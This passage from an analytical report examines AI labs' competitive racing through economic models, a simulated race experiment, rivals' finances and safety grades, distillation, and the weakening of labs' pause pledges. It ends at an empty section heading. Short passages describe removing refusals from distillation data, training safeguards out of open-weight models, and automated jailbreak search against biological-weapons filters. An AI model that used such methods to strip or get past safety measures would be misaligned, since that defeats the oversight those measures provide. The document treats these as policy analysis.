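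The model's weakest assumption for the claim about alignment funding is that safety improves at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. Nobody in the model can pay for alignment research, but the formulas can still be used to work out what would happen if somebody could. With the same α and β, and a hazard of 0.6 at any distance above the threshold, the firms could either race or pace when g is one half. If better-funded research raised g to three-quarters, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

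This is a good theoretical argument for spending profits on alignment, provided the results also make rivals' systems safer. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist however fast safety improves.

Secrecy makes pacing harder when the hazard is between the cutoffs. If firms see each other's models only on release, a firm can build a large lead before its rival finds out. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger comes only from developing AI, and a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out after a short delay, both still stop eventually, but each wants to stop second. If the delay is too long, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

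Trust also matters in this second model, because a firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, even two sensible firms race until disaster. People who say Meta and Baidu would never slow down are making this kind of assumption. If they are right, the careful lab's profits don't prevent the disaster, but their belief could cause one even if they are wrong.

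Openness can be valuable, but information increased the danger in *Racing to the Precipice* because teams in that model choose only once. They can use information to undercut each other but not to reciprocate cooperation. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who found that even in simpler races, revealing capabilities lowers risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

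### How much can one lab achieve by slowing down?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. Each lab spends another 5% on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that reaches the second stage earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three are level.

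A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough. With N labs, the required reduction per month is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning (7.5% a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three labs the result is about 8.3%. If a rule bound all three, a month's delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25%, because no lab would gain on the others.

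| | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab cuts its share by four-fifths, rivals respond | 10%, rivals 46% | 68% |
| One lab nearly stops, rivals respond | 0.06%, rivals 35% | 57% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

A lab that nearly stops its capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. That is a lot for one company, but it would practically have to leave the frontier to do it.

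Labs respond to higher safety spending by going faster, which limits the benefit. If all three labs devote 25% of their compute to safety instead of 5%, they raise capability research to 75% and leave no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1%.

Adding a lab also raises the risk in Gan's model. Two racing labs would spend only 11% of their compute on capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. A third lab that behaves the same way raises that chance to 75%, even though Gan assumes an extra lab adds no danger unless research speeds up.

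These percentages describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and sets κ so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. For this report's question, the weakest assumption is that the labs' payoffs exclude revenue from customers, so a lab in the model can't earn more by being trusted or choose to spend its earnings on safety.

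### What people did in a simulated race

Experiments can test whether people respond to rivals as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

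Choosing Unsafe also earned more points straight away, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, but could lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

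The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In a planned comparison, the researchers found no difference between the two higher levels. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

The title is stronger than the evidence for its result, which came from later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by between 27% and 34%, depending on the statistical model. For someone equally likely to choose either, a 34% increase in the odds means choosing Unsafe about 57% of the time. The p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a result, ranged from 0.048 to 0.113, so not all of them met the usual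 threshold of 0.05. In the main analysis, the pattern reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the main analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. The figure was 1.3 (p = 0.057) in another model, which allowed for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were aggressive from the start.

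The experiment is weak evidence about companies. Its players had no boards, regulators or customers, and they risked only their own small winnings, while a lab that cuts corners also endangers other people. Still, the results fit the models in which each side's restraint depends on what it sees the other do.

### When do the models favour a profitable safety-minded lab?

The models' predictions are most favourable when profits give the lab an overwhelming lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a large enough lead lets the winner be completely safe, and in Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy makes rivals stop competing seriously. A modest advantage is much less reliable. It helps most when the lab is far more careful than its rivals and only the winner's AI poses a risk, but it can do harm when the lab is only slightly more careful.

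Profits also help when they pay for safety methods that rivals adopt, since faster progress on safety can make it worthwhile for everyone to slow down. Restraint by one lab works best when it has few competitors, they can see what it is doing, and they believe that a disaster would ruin them too. If a rival would race regardless, the careful lab can use a larger budget to keep pace, but the rival's systems remain dangerous.

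None of these models contains the whole mechanism that defenders of commercial labs describe, in which customers pay a lab, the lab spends some of the money on alignment research, and the research makes later systems safer. Jensen and colleagues model labs that pay for safety but leave out customers, Gan includes customers but doesn't count the money they pay, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models labs can't buy safety. A model with all three parts could be more favourable to the claim, but it would also have to include the other use of the same money, building more capable systems sooner.

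## How do Meta, Baidu and other rivals compare in money, models and safety?

The economic models include, by assumption, a rival that spends little on safety. Meta and Baidu are the usual examples. Since 2023, Meta's advertising business has grown and the company has released what it calls a frontier model, while Baidu's profits have shrunk and its AI models have fallen behind those of other Chinese developers.

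### Why Meta doesn't have to win

Meta (2026) reported an operating profit of $13.0 billion on revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. This was 37% lower than a year earlier because Meta recorded a charge of about $10 billion to settle claims by US states over young people's safety on its apps. Without that charge, the profit would have been $22.9 billion, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

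Meta earns more than 99% of its revenue from Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, mostly through advertising. Yang (2026) reports in *Meta's third-quarter net profit was $9.86 billion* that the company's operations generated $96.9 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. Without going to investors, Meta thus brought in about four-fifths of what Anthropic raised from its share sales in November.

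Meta spends much of this cash on AI. Its capital spending, which goes mainly on data centres and their chips, was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. It expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers average about $106 billion a year through 2030.

A lab that depends on selling its models has to shrink if its customers leave and its investors lose patience. Meta could keep training new models for years even if nobody paid for the old ones. It already absorbs large losses in virtual reality. Reality Labs, its headset division, lost $4.1 billion in the third quarter, and Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion this year. A safety-minded lab could therefore win every paying customer in the AI market and still have to compete with Meta at the frontier.

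Even Meta can't spend without limit. In the third quarter, its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $2.1 billion. A New Mexico judge has ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over an old privacy scandal, though Meta plans to appeal. To keep paying for AI, it is moving money out of Reality Labs and creating a new class of shares. But half of its 2026 capital budget would still be about $70 billion, roughly what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the coming year.

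### Muse Wonder and Zuckerberg's essay

Meta used to be known in AI for its open Llama models. It has since set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Yann LeCun has left to start his own company. In April 2026, Meta announced that the division had released its first model, and Muse Wonder followed in October. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", which implies that Meta was behind the frontier in the years when people named it as the rival to beat.

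Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check, so the best way to a good outcome is "delivering superintelligence to everyone". Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a hostile column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, quotes this argument. Zuckerberg sees the main danger as one company or country monopolising the technology. He thinks falling behind China is a much bigger risk than the others, and that even a month's delay to American releases could be dangerous. He proposes monitoring if labs reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself, and new precautions if AI makes biological attacks easier.

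The worry about monopoly is reasonable, and a lab's stated concern for safety is not enough reason to trust it with that much power. But the argument is strongest for harms that people can repair before the next one occurs. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using AI to start a deadly pandemic, the chance that at least one of them would do so within a year would be about 63%. Other people's good intentions wouldn't help unless those people could stop the attack.

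The argument also leaves out alignment. People's competing interests can balance only if each person's AI does what that person wants. If it doesn't, giving everyone a copy gives more people a misaligned AI.

Meta's staff don't all share Zuckerberg's view. Dawn Song, its vice-president of AI research, signed the July 2026 statement in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to develop ways to slow AI development. Still, if Meta's leaders don't believe loss of control is the main risk, appealing to shared fear is unlikely to make them copy a burdensome safety measure. They might copy an easy one that also improves their products.

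### What happened to Baidu?

Baidu is much weaker financially. Its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.395 billion yuan (about $209 million), according to Morningstar's *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Meta | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $64.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Net profit | $9.9 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Capital spending | $34.9 billion | about $1.1 billion |
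| Free cash flow | −$2.1 billion | about −$0.7 billion |

Baidu's advertising revenue fell by 22% in a year while its AI cloud revenue rose by 94%, ifeng reported in *Baidu's third-quarter revenue flat, profit sharply down* (2026). The two changes roughly cancelled out in revenue but not in profit, because providing more cloud computing requires more chips, buildings and electricity. Excluding its video-streaming subsidiary, Baidu kept 39.4% of its revenue after direct costs, down from 47.3% a year earlier. Its adjusted operating profit, also excluding the subsidiary, fell by 56% in one quarter.

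*Baidu's second-quarter revenue falls 4%* (Caixin, 2026) attributed the continuing weakness in Baidu's advertising to AI search. AI can therefore erode the advertising profits that pay for its development. Google is more exposed to this risk than Meta because fewer people use Instagram to look things up.

Baidu won't run out of money soon. It had 276.6 billion yuan (about $41 billion) in cash and investments at the end of September, according to ifeng's *Baidu's third-quarter revenue was 30.81 billion yuan* (2026). Ignoring debts, that would last more than 14 years at the rate Baidu used cash in the third quarter, but it would cover only about fifteen weeks of Meta's capital spending.

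Baidu's models are a bigger reason to doubt that it is still a good example. Baidu introduced ERNIE 5.0 in November 2025. Caixin reported that in August 2026 the company's finance chief said it would push ERNIE back into the first tier of foundation models. This is good evidence that ERNIE had dropped out of the first tier, because finance chiefs don't usually volunteer that a product has fallen behind. Baidu's growth now comes from its cloud business. Revenue from renting out AI chips nearly tripled in a year, and revenue from outside customers using models on its Qianfan platform grew more than twelvefold. Baidu may therefore come to matter more as a cloud supplier than as a frontier developer.

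### What Chinese rules require

Chinese law restricts Baidu, contrary to the 2023 picture of it as an unrestrained competitor. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023 and require companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

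A 2024 technical standard explains how to do the assessment and lists 31 kinds of risk, from banned political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and it can refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

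These tests apply strict standards to what a model writes but, like a customer's trial, reveal little about whether it would deceive its developer. The measures also exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, and a dangerous model would first appear among those systems.

Baidu has made voluntary promises too. In December 2024 it was one of 17 Chinese companies to sign the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of a government-backed industry alliance, which cover risk testing, safety teams and data security. Unlike Meta, it did not sign the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed in Seoul earlier that year, in which developers promise to say when a model would be too dangerous to release.

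### Better examples than Baidu

Alibaba fits the argument best today. Like Meta, it has another large business, online shopping, and it has said its main goal is AGI. It launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 and reported that the model had scored near the top of coding tests. *Alibaba presents a new flagship AI model* (Syzov, 2026) reported that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's customers were already using at the start of September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. On coding, at least, Alibaba seems to be months rather than years behind the American leaders. It plans to build 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032.

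DeepSeek is a less capable rival than its fame suggests. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index using an April 2026 ranking from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index because of its continuing research, and DeepSeek released a new model, V4, soon afterwards. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

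These companies have started to restrict their best models. Alibaba had published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships, but Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that it was keeping Qwen4-Max closed and charging $1.50 per million input tokens (pieces of words). According to Syzov, Alibaba also strengthened the model's safeguards after a series of incidents raised concerns about the cyber risks of open models, and Tencent and Moonshot took similar steps. A company also has a commercial reason to keep a valuable model's weights private, so these restrictions are only modest evidence that Chinese developers have become more worried about safety.

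### The safety grades

The best comparison of the rivals' safety work is the institute's Summer 2026 index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered survey |
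|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The current-harms domain covers how models perform on safety tests, along with privacy, military use and past incidents. The existential-safety domain covers alignment research and plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

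Meta placed fourth overall, but its best grade in any domain was a C− for its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with describing risks in more detail and offering rewards to people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It recommended that Meta use measurable danger thresholds and have its framework audited, and criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Meta and every company ranked below it failed on existential safety.

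Lack of money can't explain that F. Anthropic's safety research used an estimated $400 million of computing in the third quarter, and Meta could have matched that with 0.6% of its revenue. Meta is the best evidence that profits alone don't lead to alignment research.

Z.ai and Alibaba got higher grades than Meta on current harms. China's compulsory tests of chatbot answers may partly explain this, though DeepSeek operates under the same rules and got the same grade as Meta. The institute attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation, and described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

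The index is an imperfect measure of safety. It relies mainly on what companies publish, most of which the institute can't verify. A company that writes well about mediocre work may therefore get a higher grade than one that does good work in secret. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to credit and is itself one of the indicators. For the first time, xAI, Elon Musk's company, didn't answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

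Disclosure doesn't explain the whole ranking, however. Averaging the letter grades from the five domains other than information sharing keeps the top four in the same order. Alibaba also scored almost exactly the same as Z.ai without answering any questions.

One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. This measures politics more than practice, because a company could reasonably reject the statement and still do excellent alignment research. However, it is only one of 37 indicators.

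The index's nine companies don't include Baidu or Moonshot, so it can't support the claim that Baidu neglects safety. Its evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before Muse Wonder and Qwen4-Max. The top grade was only a C+, and the experts found that the leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause, so a lab can rank first without being safe.

### How followers catch up

A follower can distil a stronger model in three steps. It sends the model a large number of questions through an ordinary paid account, keeps the answers it likes, and trains its own model to produce them. The training minimises

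loss = −log(probability that the follower's model gives the leader's answer)

If the follower's model gives an answer a 1% probability, the loss is 4.6. Raising the probability to 50% cuts the loss to 0.7. Repeating this over many answers moves the follower's model towards the leader's way of solving problems.

Distillation is cheap because the leader has already paid for the failed experiments and expert advice behind its model's answers. A follower that bought a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, would pay $50,000. It would still need a capable model to start from and chips to train it on, and it couldn't copy the leader's model before customers could use it. A follower can therefore use distillation to narrow the gap more easily than to overtake the leader.

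A follower that trains on the leader's answers may also pick up some of the leader's safety work, such as a habit of admitting uncertainty. But it can remove every refusal before training, and it gets none of the leader's monitoring, security or unpublished research.

Distillation is a particular problem for the argument that profits pay for safety, because selling access to a model also lets competitors train their own models on its outputs. If a lab kept its best model private, the model would be much harder to copy, but the lab would earn no revenue from it. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, but they have to catch those who do.

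In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Better detection could restore much of the American lead if the official is right, but if distillation is only one factor among several, Chinese developers would soon catch up anyway.

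Meta, like Chinese companies, wants to distil other labs' models. Zuckerberg's essay calls for legal protection for the practice, which Platformer reads as a way for Meta to benefit from other labs' innovations. Meta is the kind of rival that a safety-minded lab would most want to stay well ahead of, and American law may end up helping it keep up.

Open weights make catching up easier still. Followers can download a model, change it and run it on their own chips without paying the original developer. The developer can't monitor how people use the copies or take them back, and anyone with modest skills can train the safeguards away. Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed makes only Alibaba's best model harder to copy, because the company has promised to publish smaller versions of Qwen4.

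Outside alignment researchers also rely on open weights, so a lab that protects its lead by keeping its weights closed hinders some of the research it doesn't control.

### Do safer labs build better models?

Safety effort and capability seem to go together across companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest safety grades and the strongest public models. If safety and capability were unrelated, the same three of the nine companies would lead both lists by chance once in 84 times.

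Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but several others remain. Safety work may improve models, as RLHF did. Commercial success may fund safety work. Some founders may have foreseen powerful AI earlier than most people, which would explain both why they worried about safety and why their labs succeeded. Governments and journalists also ask the leading labs harder questions, which gives those labs a reason to publish the documents that earn good grades.

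The pattern depends heavily on the three leaders. Among the other six companies, Alibaba got a D− for safety but reported better coding results than a recent Claude model. Mistral had the lowest safety grade, despite being based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. The institute also chose most of the nine companies because their models were among the best, so the comparison leaves out careful developers who never reached the frontier. Including them could weaken or remove the correlation.

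A more informative comparison would follow the same companies over time and check whether those that increased their alignment work later became more competitive. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index between winter and summer 2026, then released its first frontier model in October. But Meta also spent tens of billions of dollars on chips in those months, which is a much simpler explanation for the better model.

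## Do labs keep up safety work when competition tightens?

Meta could match Anthropic's safety compute with less than 1% of its revenue, so it neglects alignment by choice. Critics of the safety-minded labs expect those labs to eventually make the same choice because of who pays for frontier models.

Only large investors and the companies that own data centres can supply the billions of dollars of compute that a new model needs. They have shareholders, so they back whichever lab seems likely to earn them the most. A lab that might refuse to release a finished model on grounds of conscience is less attractive to them. So a lab has to maximise profit, or its suppliers will give the chips to a rival. On this view, a lab will keep its safety rules and unusual corporate structure only until they interfere with profits.

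Competition could lead a lab to cut safety work even if nobody there had bad motives. The lab would first drop research that customers can't see and any promise to hold models back.

Investors' desire for returns doesn't necessarily mean that a lab must maximise profit. An investor who expects a stake to double in a year may not mind that it could have grown slightly faster. Anthropic had plenty of willing investors in 2026, so its founders could refuse some of their requests. The pressure to maximise profit should be strongest when money is scarce or a rival is gaining.

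A test of whether labs keep up safety work when competition tightens has to separate three kinds of conduct. Safety spending is the money, staff and compute a lab gives to safety work. Restraint in deployment means delaying or narrowing a model's release. Limits on use are rules about what customers may do with a model they already have. These need separating because a lab could do one without the others, for example by keeping its model out of weapons while spending nothing on alignment.

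### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured. Few labs have made such a specific promise of resources for safety.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed stock of chips. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year. If its compute grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be less than 1% of its total three years later. In the first year, though, keeping the promise would have been a large sacrifice, because ChatGPT's customers and the researchers building the next model also needed chips.

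Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get compute and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

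This case supports the critics most directly because it concerns spending on the research that profits are meant to fund. OpenAI continued alignment research, but it has never published figures that would show whether the work now spread across the company exceeds that of the team it replaced.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Each level of capability required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and Anthropic would have to stop if it couldn't put them in place.

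The company had already loosened the policy several times. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six in October 2024, and stopped requiring its basic security standard to guard against distillation. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter standard, ASL-3, to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard had to withstand. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out this lapse when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

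Anthropic had technical reasons for these changes. Testing every three months, for example, had pushed its teams to test more often at the expense of quality. The revisions also added requirements, such as a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that the company weakened its promises about future safeguards without lowering any already in place. For instance, it moved protection against government attempts to steal a model's weights to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

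Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results arrived.
- Governments had been slow to act on safety and had become more interested in competitiveness.
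- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its top security standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic's underlying argument was that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

But Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. The revision is therefore weak evidence that competition makes labs release unsafe models, but much better evidence that fear of competition changes what they will promise.

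The old promise also had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second let it lower its safeguards if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, though readers could easily think the company was "binding [itself] to the mast". Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

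Even so, they came to prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. The old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them. If a rival finds a better safeguard that costs about the same, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match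 it, without necessarily delaying anything.

As in *Racing to the Precipice*, how cautious a lab can be depends on the size of its lead. In an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It uses this threshold to define highly capable models, so its commitments about such models may soon matter. With OpenAI so close, however, Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that no one else will soon have such models, so its promise to delay may never apply.

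Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz read the new policy as containing "almost no meaningful commitments" about model releases. He objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

### The roadmap that replaced it

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic updates the list and keeps the old versions in *Previous goals*, so outsiders can compare the plans with the results.

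| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 2026 | Finished, with no follow-up goal |
| Two experimental security projects | September 2026, after moving one deadline from May | Broadly finished, with little work on physical security |
| Measures to uphold Claude's constitution | October 2026 | Retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug hunters do | January 2027 | Finished early |
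| Automatic investigation of attacks | January 2027 | Under way |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company | January 2027 | Under way |
| Broad security improvements | July 2027 | Under way |

The best result came from the search for jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic compared an automated system with outside bug hunters on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bug hunters had taken weeks or months. So Anthropic did useful safety work ahead of schedule even without a promise to pause.

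The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic used interpretability in assessing its models, as planned. It also checked a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It had planned to test its own methods thoroughly on models that it had deliberately misaligned, but did less of this testing than intended.

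Anthropic then retired the goal while it considered which goals would help alignment most. Alignment is the only one of the roadmap's four subjects (security, safeguards, alignment and policy) without a dated goal. The company may well be spending more on alignment than ever, but the public has lost its only deadline for judging that work. Williams and Freund had suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, but none of the October goals comes with a budget.

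The schedule is also tight. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. The main security improvements are due in July.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is continuing with them. METR reviewed the August report and concluded in November that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outside reviewers can catch such mistakes, but Anthropic has to commission a review only in certain circumstances. Until July, it had to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, which is less than 4% of its workforce of more than 5,000.

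### Four companies weaken their pledges

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

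Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Their bias could affect how serious they think the retreat is. It is less of a concern when judging whether the retreat happened, because anyone can check that by comparing the old documents with the new ones.

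In April 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and say publicly what it was doing. Anthropic had added its own broad exception six months earlier. There is no proof that OpenAI copied it, but eleven companies followed Anthropic in adopting frameworks, so exceptions could spread the same way. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their promises without adopting the roadmap and reports that came with it.

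This is the most general evidence for the critics' argument, since four companies with different owners and finances moved in the same direction. But it concerns promises of restraint rather than safety budgets. A company could also weaken a pledge without ever releasing a model that the old pledge would have blocked.

### Researchers who quit

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT.

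Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts accusing AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her.

Giving up shares in a company about to go public is strong evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic spends on safety. Cutting corners could mean less alignment research, hastier testing or poorer security, and any of these can happen while a lab's safety budget grows. People who leave in protest also get much more publicity than people who think the work is going well and stay.

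Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more informative reply. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, even though he had every reason to defend his own department. His answer suggests that the funding hasn't yet achieved its purpose, which is a different problem from the funding running out. It also counts in Anthropic's favour that he could say this publicly. The company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

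Resignations can also hurt a lab's ability to do alignment research. A reputation for safety is meant to attract researchers like Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Coxon, by contrast, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan, citing former employees and others who knew the company well, reported that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. If that view spreads, Anthropic will have to pay alignment researchers more or do without some of the best ones.

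### Refusing the Pentagon

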